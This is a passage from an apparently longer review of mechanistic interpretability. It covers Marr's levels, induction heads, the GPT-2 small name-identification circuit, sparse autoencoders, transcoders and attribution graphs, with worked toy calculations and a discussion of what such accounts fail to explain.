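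This dispute matters less to interpretability than one might expect, because both sides would deny that an account is a complete mechanistic explanation of what a network does unless it identifies what fills the functional roles. Weiskopf and Shapiro defend functional explanations as good explanations, but not as descriptions of mechanisms. Piccinini and Craver count them as mechanistic but incomplete.

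### Marr's three levels

Interpretability researchers often describe their results as algorithms, a term that doesn't fit neatly under either functional analysis or mechanism. The usual framework for discussing algorithms comes from David Marr, a vision neuroscientist who held that we should explain any information-processing system at three levels. For a cash register, one of his examples, the computational level concerns what the register does and why. It adds because, among other reasons, a customer's total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the items. The algorithmic level concerns how the register represents numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding the digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level concerns the wheels or transistors that perform those steps.

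Philosophers disagree about how much the computational level can explain by itself. Oron Shagrir and William Bechtel, whose view Rumana describes in *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, think it explains why a mechanism suits its task, by showing that the two are the same when described abstractly enough. Frances Egan goes further and argues that we can explain a capacity by identifying the mathematical function a system computes and showing why computing it amounts to having the capacity in the system's normal surroundings. We can do this without knowing how the system computes the function, so Egan, like Shapiro, denies that leaving out the structure makes an explanation incomplete.

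Mazviita Chirimuuta similarly argues that some models in neuroscience explain why a certain computation is an efficient solution to a problem, whatever circuitry performs it. Craver and Kaplan reply, according to Hochstein, that such models still describe mechanisms, only abstractly, and that what they omit limits what they explain. Egan and Chirimuuta are convincing about why a system should add, but to learn how it adds, we have to look at the other two levels.

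An algorithm is a series of steps in a definite order, so it resembles the activities and organisation of a mechanism. It also resembles a functional analysis, because it does not specify what carries out the steps. Wheels and transistors can both carry digits, for example. The claim that a language model adds by carrying digits can be taken more or less literally. If it means only that the model gives the same answers as a person who carries digits, it is a how-possibly explanation, because a model that counted up one unit at a time would give those answers too. If it means that some internal state holds the carried digit and affects the next column, it is a causal claim, which we could test by changing that state. An algorithm in this second sense is a mechanism sketch that describes the organisation but not yet the parts.

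Marr's levels are also easy to confuse with levels of mechanism, in which things at a lower level are working parts of something at a higher level. Marr's three levels are descriptions of the same system. An algorithm is therefore not a part of a computation, and moving from the algorithm to the implementation does not have to mean moving to anything smaller.

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) recommend that interpretability researchers work at all three levels and use what they learn at one to guide the search at the others. They cite research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help with processing but understood what each one contributed much better once they had worked out what computational steps the task might require.

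### Language models as experimental subjects

Many researchers study language models much as psychologists study people, by giving them tests. Angius and colleagues classify this work as functional analysis and discuss three examples. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that have long been surpassed, so the scores are only of historical interest. The question here is what kind of explanation such tests can support.

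The first example is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Michal Kosinski gave several versions of GPT a classic test in which a character in a story has a belief that the reader knows to be false. To pass one task, a model had to answer 16 prompts correctly across 8 scenarios. GPT-3.5 performed about as well as a three-year-old child and GPT-4 about as well as a seven-year-old. Models with fewer than 100 billion parameters showed no sign of the ability.

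Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster tested entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to things through a text. The models received a description of several boxes and their contents, then a series of operations that moved objects around, and had to output the contents of a given box. GPT-3.5 was right more than 90% of the time after one operation but just over 25% of the time after seven.

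Han and colleagues studied property induction, which means extending a property from some categories to others. For example, people who learn that cats have sesamoid bones are readier to believe that lions have them than that giraffes do. GPT-4 judged such arguments much as people do, but it did not reproduce one effect. When people hear that cats and lions have these bones, they may suspect that all mammals do, but hearing that crocodiles have them too weakens the conclusion about mammals.

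Angius and colleagues see these studies as steps in an analysis of linguistic ability. The general ability breaks down into sub-capacities such as theory of mind, and each sub-capacity breaks down into the ability to pass certain tests. They don't take a position on whether the models have theory of mind, and they point out that critics who deny that they do would say the analysis had picked the wrong sub-capacities. They add that even a correct analysis would not yet be an explanation by Cummins's standard, because it would lack role fillers. Nobody running these tests knows which components of the network perform which sub-function.

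They are right about the role fillers, but the studies hardly qualify as functional analyses. Passing a false-belief test is evidence that a model has theory of mind, but it isn't one of the simpler capacities that make up theory of mind. A functional analysis would have to list those capacities, such as remembering what each character has seen and keeping that separate from the facts. Theory of mind is also hardly simpler than the linguistic ability it is meant to explain, so by Cummins's criterion this is not a very interesting analysis.

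Entity tracking is a better candidate because it divides into simpler capacities, such as noticing when a new thing appears, recognising later references to it, and updating its state. We can also infer a little about the procedure from the pattern of errors. If each operation had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, and a model never recovered from a mistake, accuracy after seven operations would be about 48%. GPT-3.5 did much worse than that, so its errors did not simply accumulate at that constant rate. GPT-4's mistake about crocodiles could similarly come from a procedure that just adds up the support from each premise, because such a procedure would count crocodiles as one more animal with the bones. But this is only a how-possibly explanation, and more tests of the same kind would not show which part of the network does the adding, if any part does.

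### Three grades of account

An invented example will help distinguish accounts that people tend to confuse. A language model receives a story in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Ben then moves them to a bag. When asked where Anna will look for her keys, the model outputs "drawer".

A functional account breaks this capacity into sub-capacities. The model has to register where Anna last saw the keys, keep that separate from where they are now, and use the earlier location when the question is about Anna. Further tests could support or undermine this account, for example by varying whether Anna sees Ben move the keys. The account would still attribute these sub-capacities to the whole model, without identifying the parts that carry them out.

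A localised account assigns the sub-capacities to components. Researchers might use activation patching to find that a few attention heads carry the information about where Anna last saw the keys. If they replace those heads' outputs with outputs from a story in which she left the keys on a shelf, the model answers "shelf". *Wholes and Their Parts in Cognitive Psychology* distinguishes the two accounts by whether they explain a capacity of the whole system through its other capacities or through what it is made of.

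A mechanistic account also explains how each component performs its function. It would describe what in the story the heads' queries match, which positions the heads read from, what they copy, and how a later component uses the result to raise the score for "drawer". Only such an account specifies activities and organisation as well as parts.

Most confusion arises between the last two. Like Hu and colleagues, Vilas and colleagues complain that many interpretability researchers stop once they have located a component that affects a behaviour. This can cause practical problems. For example, researchers who had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model expected those layers to be the right place to edit a fact, but later work found that the location poorly predicted where editing would succeed. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have been wrong about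 what operation the layers perform, because nobody had yet worked out step by step how the model produces the answer.

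## Attention-head circuits put to the test

Two accounts of transformer behaviour are among the field's strongest candidates for mechanistic explanations. One covers how small models continue a repeated sequence, and the other covers how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, chooses the right name to finish a sentence. Both identify the attention heads responsible and describe what each head does and how the heads depend on one another.

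### How an induction head works

Given the text A B C A, a model that can use the pattern should predict B next, because B followed A last time. Elhage and colleagues worked out how two attention heads do this in simplified two-layer transformers that have no MLPs.

1. A previous-token head in layer 1 attends to the position just before its own, meaning that it draws nearly all of its average from there. At B, it copies information about A into the residual stream. The stream at that position now shows both that the token is B and that the token before it was A.

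2. An induction head in layer 2 acts at the final A. Its query depends on the current token, but its keys depend on what the previous-token head wrote. The query for A therefore matches the key at B, and the induction head attends to B.

3. The induction head copies information about B to the final position, which raises the logit for B.

A one-layer model can't do this, because its heads compute their keys before any head has written the preceding token into the residual stream. Its heads can copy tokens, but only based on which tokens tended to follow which in the training data.

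Each head has four weight matrices, but Elhage and colleagues show that the head's behaviour depends only on two products of them. The query-key matrix, W_QK, determines where the head reads from. If x is the stream at the current position and y the stream at an earlier one, the strength of the match is xᵀW_QK y. The output-value matrix, W_OV, determines what the head writes. A head that attends fully to the earlier position adds W_OV y to the stream at the current one.

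This gives a way to measure how much a later head reads of what an earlier head wrote. The later head can read it through its keys, its queries or its values. For keys, the composition score is

K-composition = ‖W_QK(later) W_OV(earlier)‖ / (‖W_QK(later)‖ ‖W_OV(earlier)‖)

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK(later), and V-composition uses W_OV(later) instead. The post *formalizing composition* gives the general form, in which one multiplies the matrix that writes by the matrix that reads and divides by the size of each. Elhage and colleagues then subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes.

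Angius and colleagues print the formulas for keys and queries with W_QK(earlier) where Elhage and colleagues have W_OV(earlier). With W_QK, the score cannot measure what it is supposed to, because the earlier head's W_QK determines only where that head reads from. The score would stay the same even if the head wrote something different.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a residual stream has four numbers at each position. The first two encode the current token, (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The last two are zero until the previous-token head copies the preceding token into them. For the text A B A, the stream changes as follows.

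| Position | Token | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | B | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| 3 | A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Suppose the induction head's W_QK multiplies the current token at position 3 by the preceding token recorded at each position, then scales the result by 5, giving match scores of 0, 5 and 0. A softmax converts these scores into about 98.7% of the attention for position 2 and about 0.7% for each of the other two positions. If the head copies the token at each position in proportion to its attention, it adds 0.987 to the score for B and 0.013 to the score for A.

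The two matrices behind the K-composition score are

W_OV(earlier) = [0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0; 1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0]

W_QK(later) = [0 0 5 0; 0 0 0 5; 0 0 0 0; 0 0 0 0]

with semicolons between rows. The product W_QK(later) W_OV(earlier) has two entries of 5 and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √50. The norms of the separate matrices are √50 and √2. The K-composition score is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, while the scores for queries and values are both zero.

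Random matrices would score about 1/√4, or 0.5, in this four-dimensional stream, so 0.71 is less impressive than it looks. In GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions, the baseline is about 0.04.

Changing both 5s to −5 leaves the composition score at 0.71, but the head then attends to every position except the one it should. A high score therefore shows that the heads are connected, but not what the connection does.

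Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by checking eigenvalues. Roughly, a matrix with positive eigenvalues maps vectors towards themselves, so tokens match or promote themselves, and one with negative eigenvalues does the reverse. In the two-layer model they studied, all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for matching and for copying. The check could have failed, because a high composition score doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. It isn't conclusive, since a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some of the tokens it is meant to copy.

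They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, although the model could not have learned the order of these tokens from its training data.

### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

Induction heads continue repeated sequences, but interest in them grew because they might also explain in-context learning. This is a model's ability to make better use of a text as the text gets longer, without any change to the model's weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They measured in-context learning by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th.

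"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, most of the improvement in in-context learning came abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. The models' advantage at the 500th token over the 50th rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, which means that they gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th. Their mistakes also changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

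The timing could still be a coincidence of a sort. Perhaps this is when models first learn to combine layers at all, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that every head could mix the key at each position with the key before it:

new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1, during training. This change makes a previous-token head unnecessary, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. One-layer models normally develop very little in-context learning, but they did develop it with this change, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. The one-layer result rules out the rival explanation for that case, because a one-layer model has no layers to combine. It doesn't show that large models rely on the same mechanism when they have others available.

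Ablation gave the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their largest models and described their evidence there as correlational.

Olsson and colleagues also changed what "induction head" means. Because they could not trace the mechanism through MLPs, they counted any head that attends to the right token in a repeated random sequence and raises its logit. Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model pass this test and also do more abstract things, such as attending to the corresponding word when a sentence appears in English, French and German. But the new definition covers only what a head does, not how it does it. They report evidence of a second method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction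 head then attends to the position after it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, a rival candidate for explaining in-context learning. If a prompt gives ten words with their opposites and then an eleventh word, the output of a function vector head seems to encode the task of giving the opposite. To find such heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the prompt so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from prompts with correct answers, and measure how far this restores the right answer.

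Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, no head was in both the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads. But function vector heads usually scored higher on induction than 90% of heads, so ablating induction heads can easily remove some function vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters reduced accuracy on such tasks about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy severely. The comparison with random heads is essential because removing any large group of heads is likely to do some harm. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) uses the same control in models of up to a billion parameters.

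The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' own measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more to this difference than function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The earlier work had therefore explained part of one phenomenon, but readers had taken it to explain a different one with the same name.

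Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads behaved like induction heads early in training and changed later, but they saw no heads change in the other direction. They speculate that induction may help a model learn the more complex function vector method. Barez and colleagues (2026) say that induction becomes more complicated in larger models with MLPs but still works by matching repeated sequences. That is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's results, because a model can use one mechanism to continue repeated sequences and another to learn tasks from examples.

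### A circuit for choosing the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, a complete model with MLPs. They gave it unfinished sentences like "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". They call this task indirect object identification. Across 100,000 examples, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

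One simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that the model does something like this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they divide into seven classes. The table lists the classes in roughly the order in which information moves through the circuit.

| Class | Heads | Acts at | Attends to | Job |
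|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Provides the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
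| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | "Mary" | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Mostly the names | Takes over when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a version of activation patching that changes only what one component sends directly to another. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits and found the name movers. They then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and continued in this way back to the start of the circuit.

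The S-Inhibition heads are the most interesting step. The "S" stands for the subject, "John". These heads send the name movers two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate the signals, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one signal or both had changed. The following formula fits the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

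Each variable is 1 when its signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name variable is 0 when the signal concerns an unrelated name. With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The position signal matters more than twice as much as the name signal, which the simple three-step procedure does not predict.

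The induction heads also do something unexpected in this circuit. In the original account, an induction head that attends to "went" would raise the score for "went". Here, its output matters because it indicates where the first "John" is. This fits Cummins's view that a component has a function only relative to an analysis of some capacity. The label "induction head" describes what a head does on repeated random text, and we still have to find out what it contributes elsewhere.

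To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. They did not ablate the MLPs, so the 87% is for the 26 heads plus all the model's MLPs.

The figure is also a poor guide to whether the circuit is complete. A simpler circuit with about half as many heads, and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether the circuit and the full model still behaved alike after the same heads were removed from both. They did when the heads were chosen at random or belonged to one class. But a search for the most damaging combinations found some that left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference.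 The model evidently has other ways of finding the name, which the circuit leaves out.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether mentioning Mary twice would confuse the model, as it should if the model relies on detecting repeated names. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the clauses raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while a similar sentence about John did no harm. They admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit. They found that the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which their account does not cover.

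### How the two accounts score

The table applies the five requirements to both accounts.

| Requirement | Induction in a two-layer model | Name circuit in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Defined phenomenon | Met | Met, for 15 sentence templates |
| Identified parts | Met | Partly met: no MLPs |
| Specified activities | Met | Partly met: clearest for the name movers |
| Specified organisation | Met | Mostly met |
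| Evidence that it is how the system works | Met | Partly met: fails the hardest completeness test |

The induction account meets the requirements only as an explanation of how a small attention-only model continues repeated sequences. As an explanation of in-context learning in large models, it fails the first requirement, because "in-context learning" covers at least two phenomena, and the evidence that it meets the last requirement is much weaker.

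After publication, Elhage and colleagues discovered that a software bug had distorted their diagram of composition scores. The corrected diagram still showed a strong connection to the previous-token head, but it showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. This adds a part to the explanation of induction heads without changing the basic explanation.

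The choice of parts is more debatable for the name circuit. Three name movers do essentially the same job, so the class may be a better unit than the single head. But the backup class is hardly a unit. Wang and colleagues chose its eight heads because each had an effect above 2% after they ablated the name movers. Four behave like name movers, but the rest do various other things, including attending to the wrong name.

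Angius and colleagues argue that the induction head is a mechanism with several levels. Its entities include layers, tokens, matrices and vectors, and its causal relations are the operations that the matrices perform on the vectors. Copying and prefix matching (finding where the current token appeared before) are one level down. In-context learning, to which the induction head contributes, is one level up.

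The lower half of this hierarchy is sound, except that prefix matching takes two heads working together, so it doesn't correspond to a part inside the induction head. The upper half is much weaker. Angius and colleagues rely on Olsson and colleagues' evidence, but a lower-level component has to be a working part of the mechanism above it. If ablating induction heads does no more harm than ablating random heads, induction heads are probably not an important part of the mechanism by which larger models learn tasks from examples, unless other heads compensate for the loss. Angius and colleagues do acknowledge that higher-level accounts leave some roles unfilled, which makes these accounts mechanism sketches.

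Vilas and colleagues criticise studies that stop at locating a component, and their criticism also applies to studies that map a whole circuit without breaking it down into parts that perform activities. They cite the work of Wang and colleagues as a good example of how to break a circuit down this way.

The exemption is fair for the name movers, but the complaint applies to other parts of the same circuit. Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why the S-Inhibition heads attend where they do, and they know even less about the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of these left the model unable to do the task. The MLPs must therefore contribute something, but Wang and colleagues don't explain what.

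The complaint applies most strongly to function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt have good evidence that these heads matter, but can only conjecture that they perform more abstract computations than induction heads. Researchers have hardly begun to explain how function vector heads work, even though they seem to matter more than the better-understood induction heads when larger models learn from examples.

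Neither original account explains how training produced heads that match the right things. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) have begun to explain this in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional region of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time the head took to appear grew with the square of the text's length.

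This is an etiological explanation, and a constitutive explanation can be complete without it. But the unexplained attention of the S-Inhibition heads is a gap, because it is part of what the trained model does every time it completes one of these sentences.

### What checking the weights adds

Patching and ablation show what happens on the inputs researchers try. If changing one head's output changes what another head does, there must be some route between them, at least for those inputs. The weights are the same for every input, so checking them can show whether the heads are directly connected and what that connection would do with other tokens. In the two-layer model, the weight matrices explain why induction works even on random text.

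Mechanistic Validity's *MDC / Glennan New Mechanism*, a guide to testing claims about circuits, recommends checking the weights for evidence that the parts are organised as claimed. The guide adds that the model may not use a connection in the weights on a given input. The high composition score in the toy model, for example, does not show whether the text ever contained a repeated token. Evidence from the weights about what a connection could do therefore complements experiments on activations, which show whether the model uses it.

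The guide's formula multiplies what one head writes by the matrix that produces another head's queries, so it suits the connection between the S-Inhibition heads and the name movers. It would miss the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head, which runs through the keys. In the toy model, the query score was zero even though the two heads worked together perfectly.

Wang and colleagues checked the name movers' weights by taking the stream at the position of a name, multiplying it by a name mover's W_OV, and converting the result into token scores. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This is good evidence that name movers copy names in general, not just in the sentences used to find them.

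They did not have time to do equivalent checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads. Checking the duplicate-token heads would have shown whether their W_QK matches identical tokens and whether their W_OV copies positions. For the induction heads, path patching still provides some evidence about which of the two proposed methods GPT-2 uses here. Changing the inputs to their keys had a clear effect, which was traced back to the previous-token heads, while changing the inputs to their queries had no significant effect. This favours the method Elhage and colleagues described over the one that works by moving forward from a copied position. Checking the weights could show whether the same connection would work for tokens other than the names in the test sentences.

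Weight checks are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. Multiplying two heads' matrices measures only the direct connection between them, but Wang and colleagues' path patching also let information pass through any MLPs in between. Two heads in GPT-2 small could therefore have a composition score no higher than chance even if one affects the other through an MLP that transforms its output.

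## Features and the paths between them

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for choosing names does not explain the MLPs of GPT-2 small. Explaining an MLP neuron by neuron is difficult because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that an attention head or a whole MLP also plays many unrelated roles across different texts, and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) makes the same criticism of explanations that cite induction heads.

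The usual explanation is superposition. A model has more properties to keep track of than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons. Suppose a model has only two neurons and represents three properties as directions 120 degrees apart:

property 1 = (1, 0), property 2 = (−0.5, 0.87), property 3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation changes with all three properties, so we can learn little from it alone, but each direction represents one property. Researchers needed a way to find such directions without knowing in advance which properties a model represents.

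### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to copy a model's activations. It first converts them into a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Angius and colleagues give the equations:

z = f(Ma + b)

a′ = Mᵀz

Here a is the vector of activations, z is the list of feature activations, and a′ is the copy. Each row of M is the direction of one feature, b adjusts how easily each feature becomes active, and f usually sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises a quantity such as

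‖a − a′‖² + λ × (the sum of the entries of z)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Grindrod (2026) explains in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that without the second penalty, the autoencoder could pass its input through unchanged.

For the two-neuron model, let the rows of M be the three directions and let b be zero. When only property 1 is present, a is (1, 0) and Ma is (1, −0.5, −0.5). Setting the negative numbers to zero gives z = (1, 0, 0), which rebuilds (1, 0) exactly. When properties 1 and 2 are both present, a is (0.5, 0.87) and z is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The right two features are active, but z rebuilds a at half its size. Superposition works best when few properties occur together.

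The set of directions is called a dictionary. Grindrod mentions dictionaries ranging from 4,096 features for a one-layer model to 34 million for a version of Claude. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, often with help from another language model.

### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder shows what information the activations contain, but not how the model computes it. To study the computation, researchers use a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

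Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(W_enc(k) × stream at layer k)

predicted MLP output at layer n = sum over k ≤ n of W_dec(k→n) × features at layer k

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Substituting the predicted MLP outputs for the real ones produces a "replacement model". The best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a test limited to prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident.

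To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns and rescaling steps at their values in the original model. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. The added errors guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

With these values fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

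A(s→t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

so a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 contributes 6. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers remove the least influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group similar features by hand.

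### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "calc: 36+59=". The model answers 95, and the graph suggests it does so as follows.

1. Features at the two numbers represent each number itself, its last digit and its approximate size.

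2. On one path, the features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

3. On a parallel path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path works at an intermediate precision.

4. The paths combine to activate features for a sum ending in 95, which raise the score of "95".

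The combination features in step 2 look like an unnecessary detour, but Ameisen and colleagues show why the model needs something like them. A feature or neuron adds up its inputs and then applies a threshold. Before the threshold, its value for two numbers x and y has the form g(x) + h(y) + c. It follows that

value(1, 4) + value(2, 3) = value(1, 3) + value(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one value on the right must be positive. The feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore cannot turn separate information about two numbers into a general "the sum is 5" feature.

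To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set features in the original model to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left "near 92" mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, but the model answered 91. The first result is good evidence that the two paths are partly separate, but the second suggests that the account of how they combine is incomplete.

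When asked how it got 95, Claude answered that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a how-possibly explanation of its own behaviour, because nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

The combination feature for 6 and 9 also became active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The year is the volume number plus 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature has the same function in different contexts. Similarly, Wang and colleagues' check of the weights showed that name movers copy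 names outside the test sentences.

Of the five requirements, this account meets the one for the phenomenon well and those for activities and organisation fairly well. Attention heads must bring information about 36 and 59 to the position of the equals sign, but the graph does not explain why they attend to those numbers. Addition is also a favourable case. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

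### What the graph leaves out

A graph that doesn't explain attention can be almost useless. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to the earlier "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", which is the interesting part of induction. On this example, the newer method explains less than the analysis of two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues published four years earlier.

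The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt, but not to whatever made the model prefer 1945 to 1776. The tests don't identify that cause either, because the researchers kept attention patterns fixed when they changed features.

Attention is hard to add to the paths between features because it depends on pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 features are active at each token, so comparing two positions could involve about 55,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues propose calculating each pair's contribution, and suspect that a dictionary for the attention layers would make the results easier to read.

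The second omission is whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 11.5% for the 18-layer model. The graph represents this error as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no causes themselves. When the model refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request.

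The graph also omits inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This comparison works when somebody already suspects what is being suppressed.

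Finally, a graph doesn't show how the directions of its features relate to one another. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers in a few dimensions that track their size and their remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Many of the separate addition features may therefore be fragments of one regular structure. But some important features, such as the one for numbers that start with 95, have no simple description in terms of remainders.

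Researchers have since recovered some of what these graphs lose. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons, which avoids a transcoder's reconstruction errors. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. Grindrod describes "Matryoshka" autoencoders, which learn nested groups of features and so preserve some of the relations between general and specific features. Neuronpedia, a website about model internals, presents replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

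### When the replacement computes something else

These omissions matter more because what an attribution graph does include may also be wrong. The graph describes the replacement model, which may produce the same outputs as the original network in a different way.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a network that computes absolute values. For each input number x, it calculates

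y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this method. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical: 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that recognised this one input, which we can call p, and produced the right output for it:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

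The original network does not treat p differently from other inputs, but the transcoder memorised it. The network's own method needs three active features for this input, while memorising needs only one, so the penalty on active features favoured the wrong mechanism.

A small change to the input reveals the difference. Suppose λ is 1, b is 2, and only the memorised feature is active. Lowering the second input from 1 to 0.9 lowers all three of the transcoder's outputs to 0.9, whereas in the original network only the second output falls. To correct this, Olah penalised the transcoder when its outputs responded to small input changes differently from the network's. This removed the memorised feature, though some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents this as a preliminary result, and doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in real models, where superposition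 blurs these responses.

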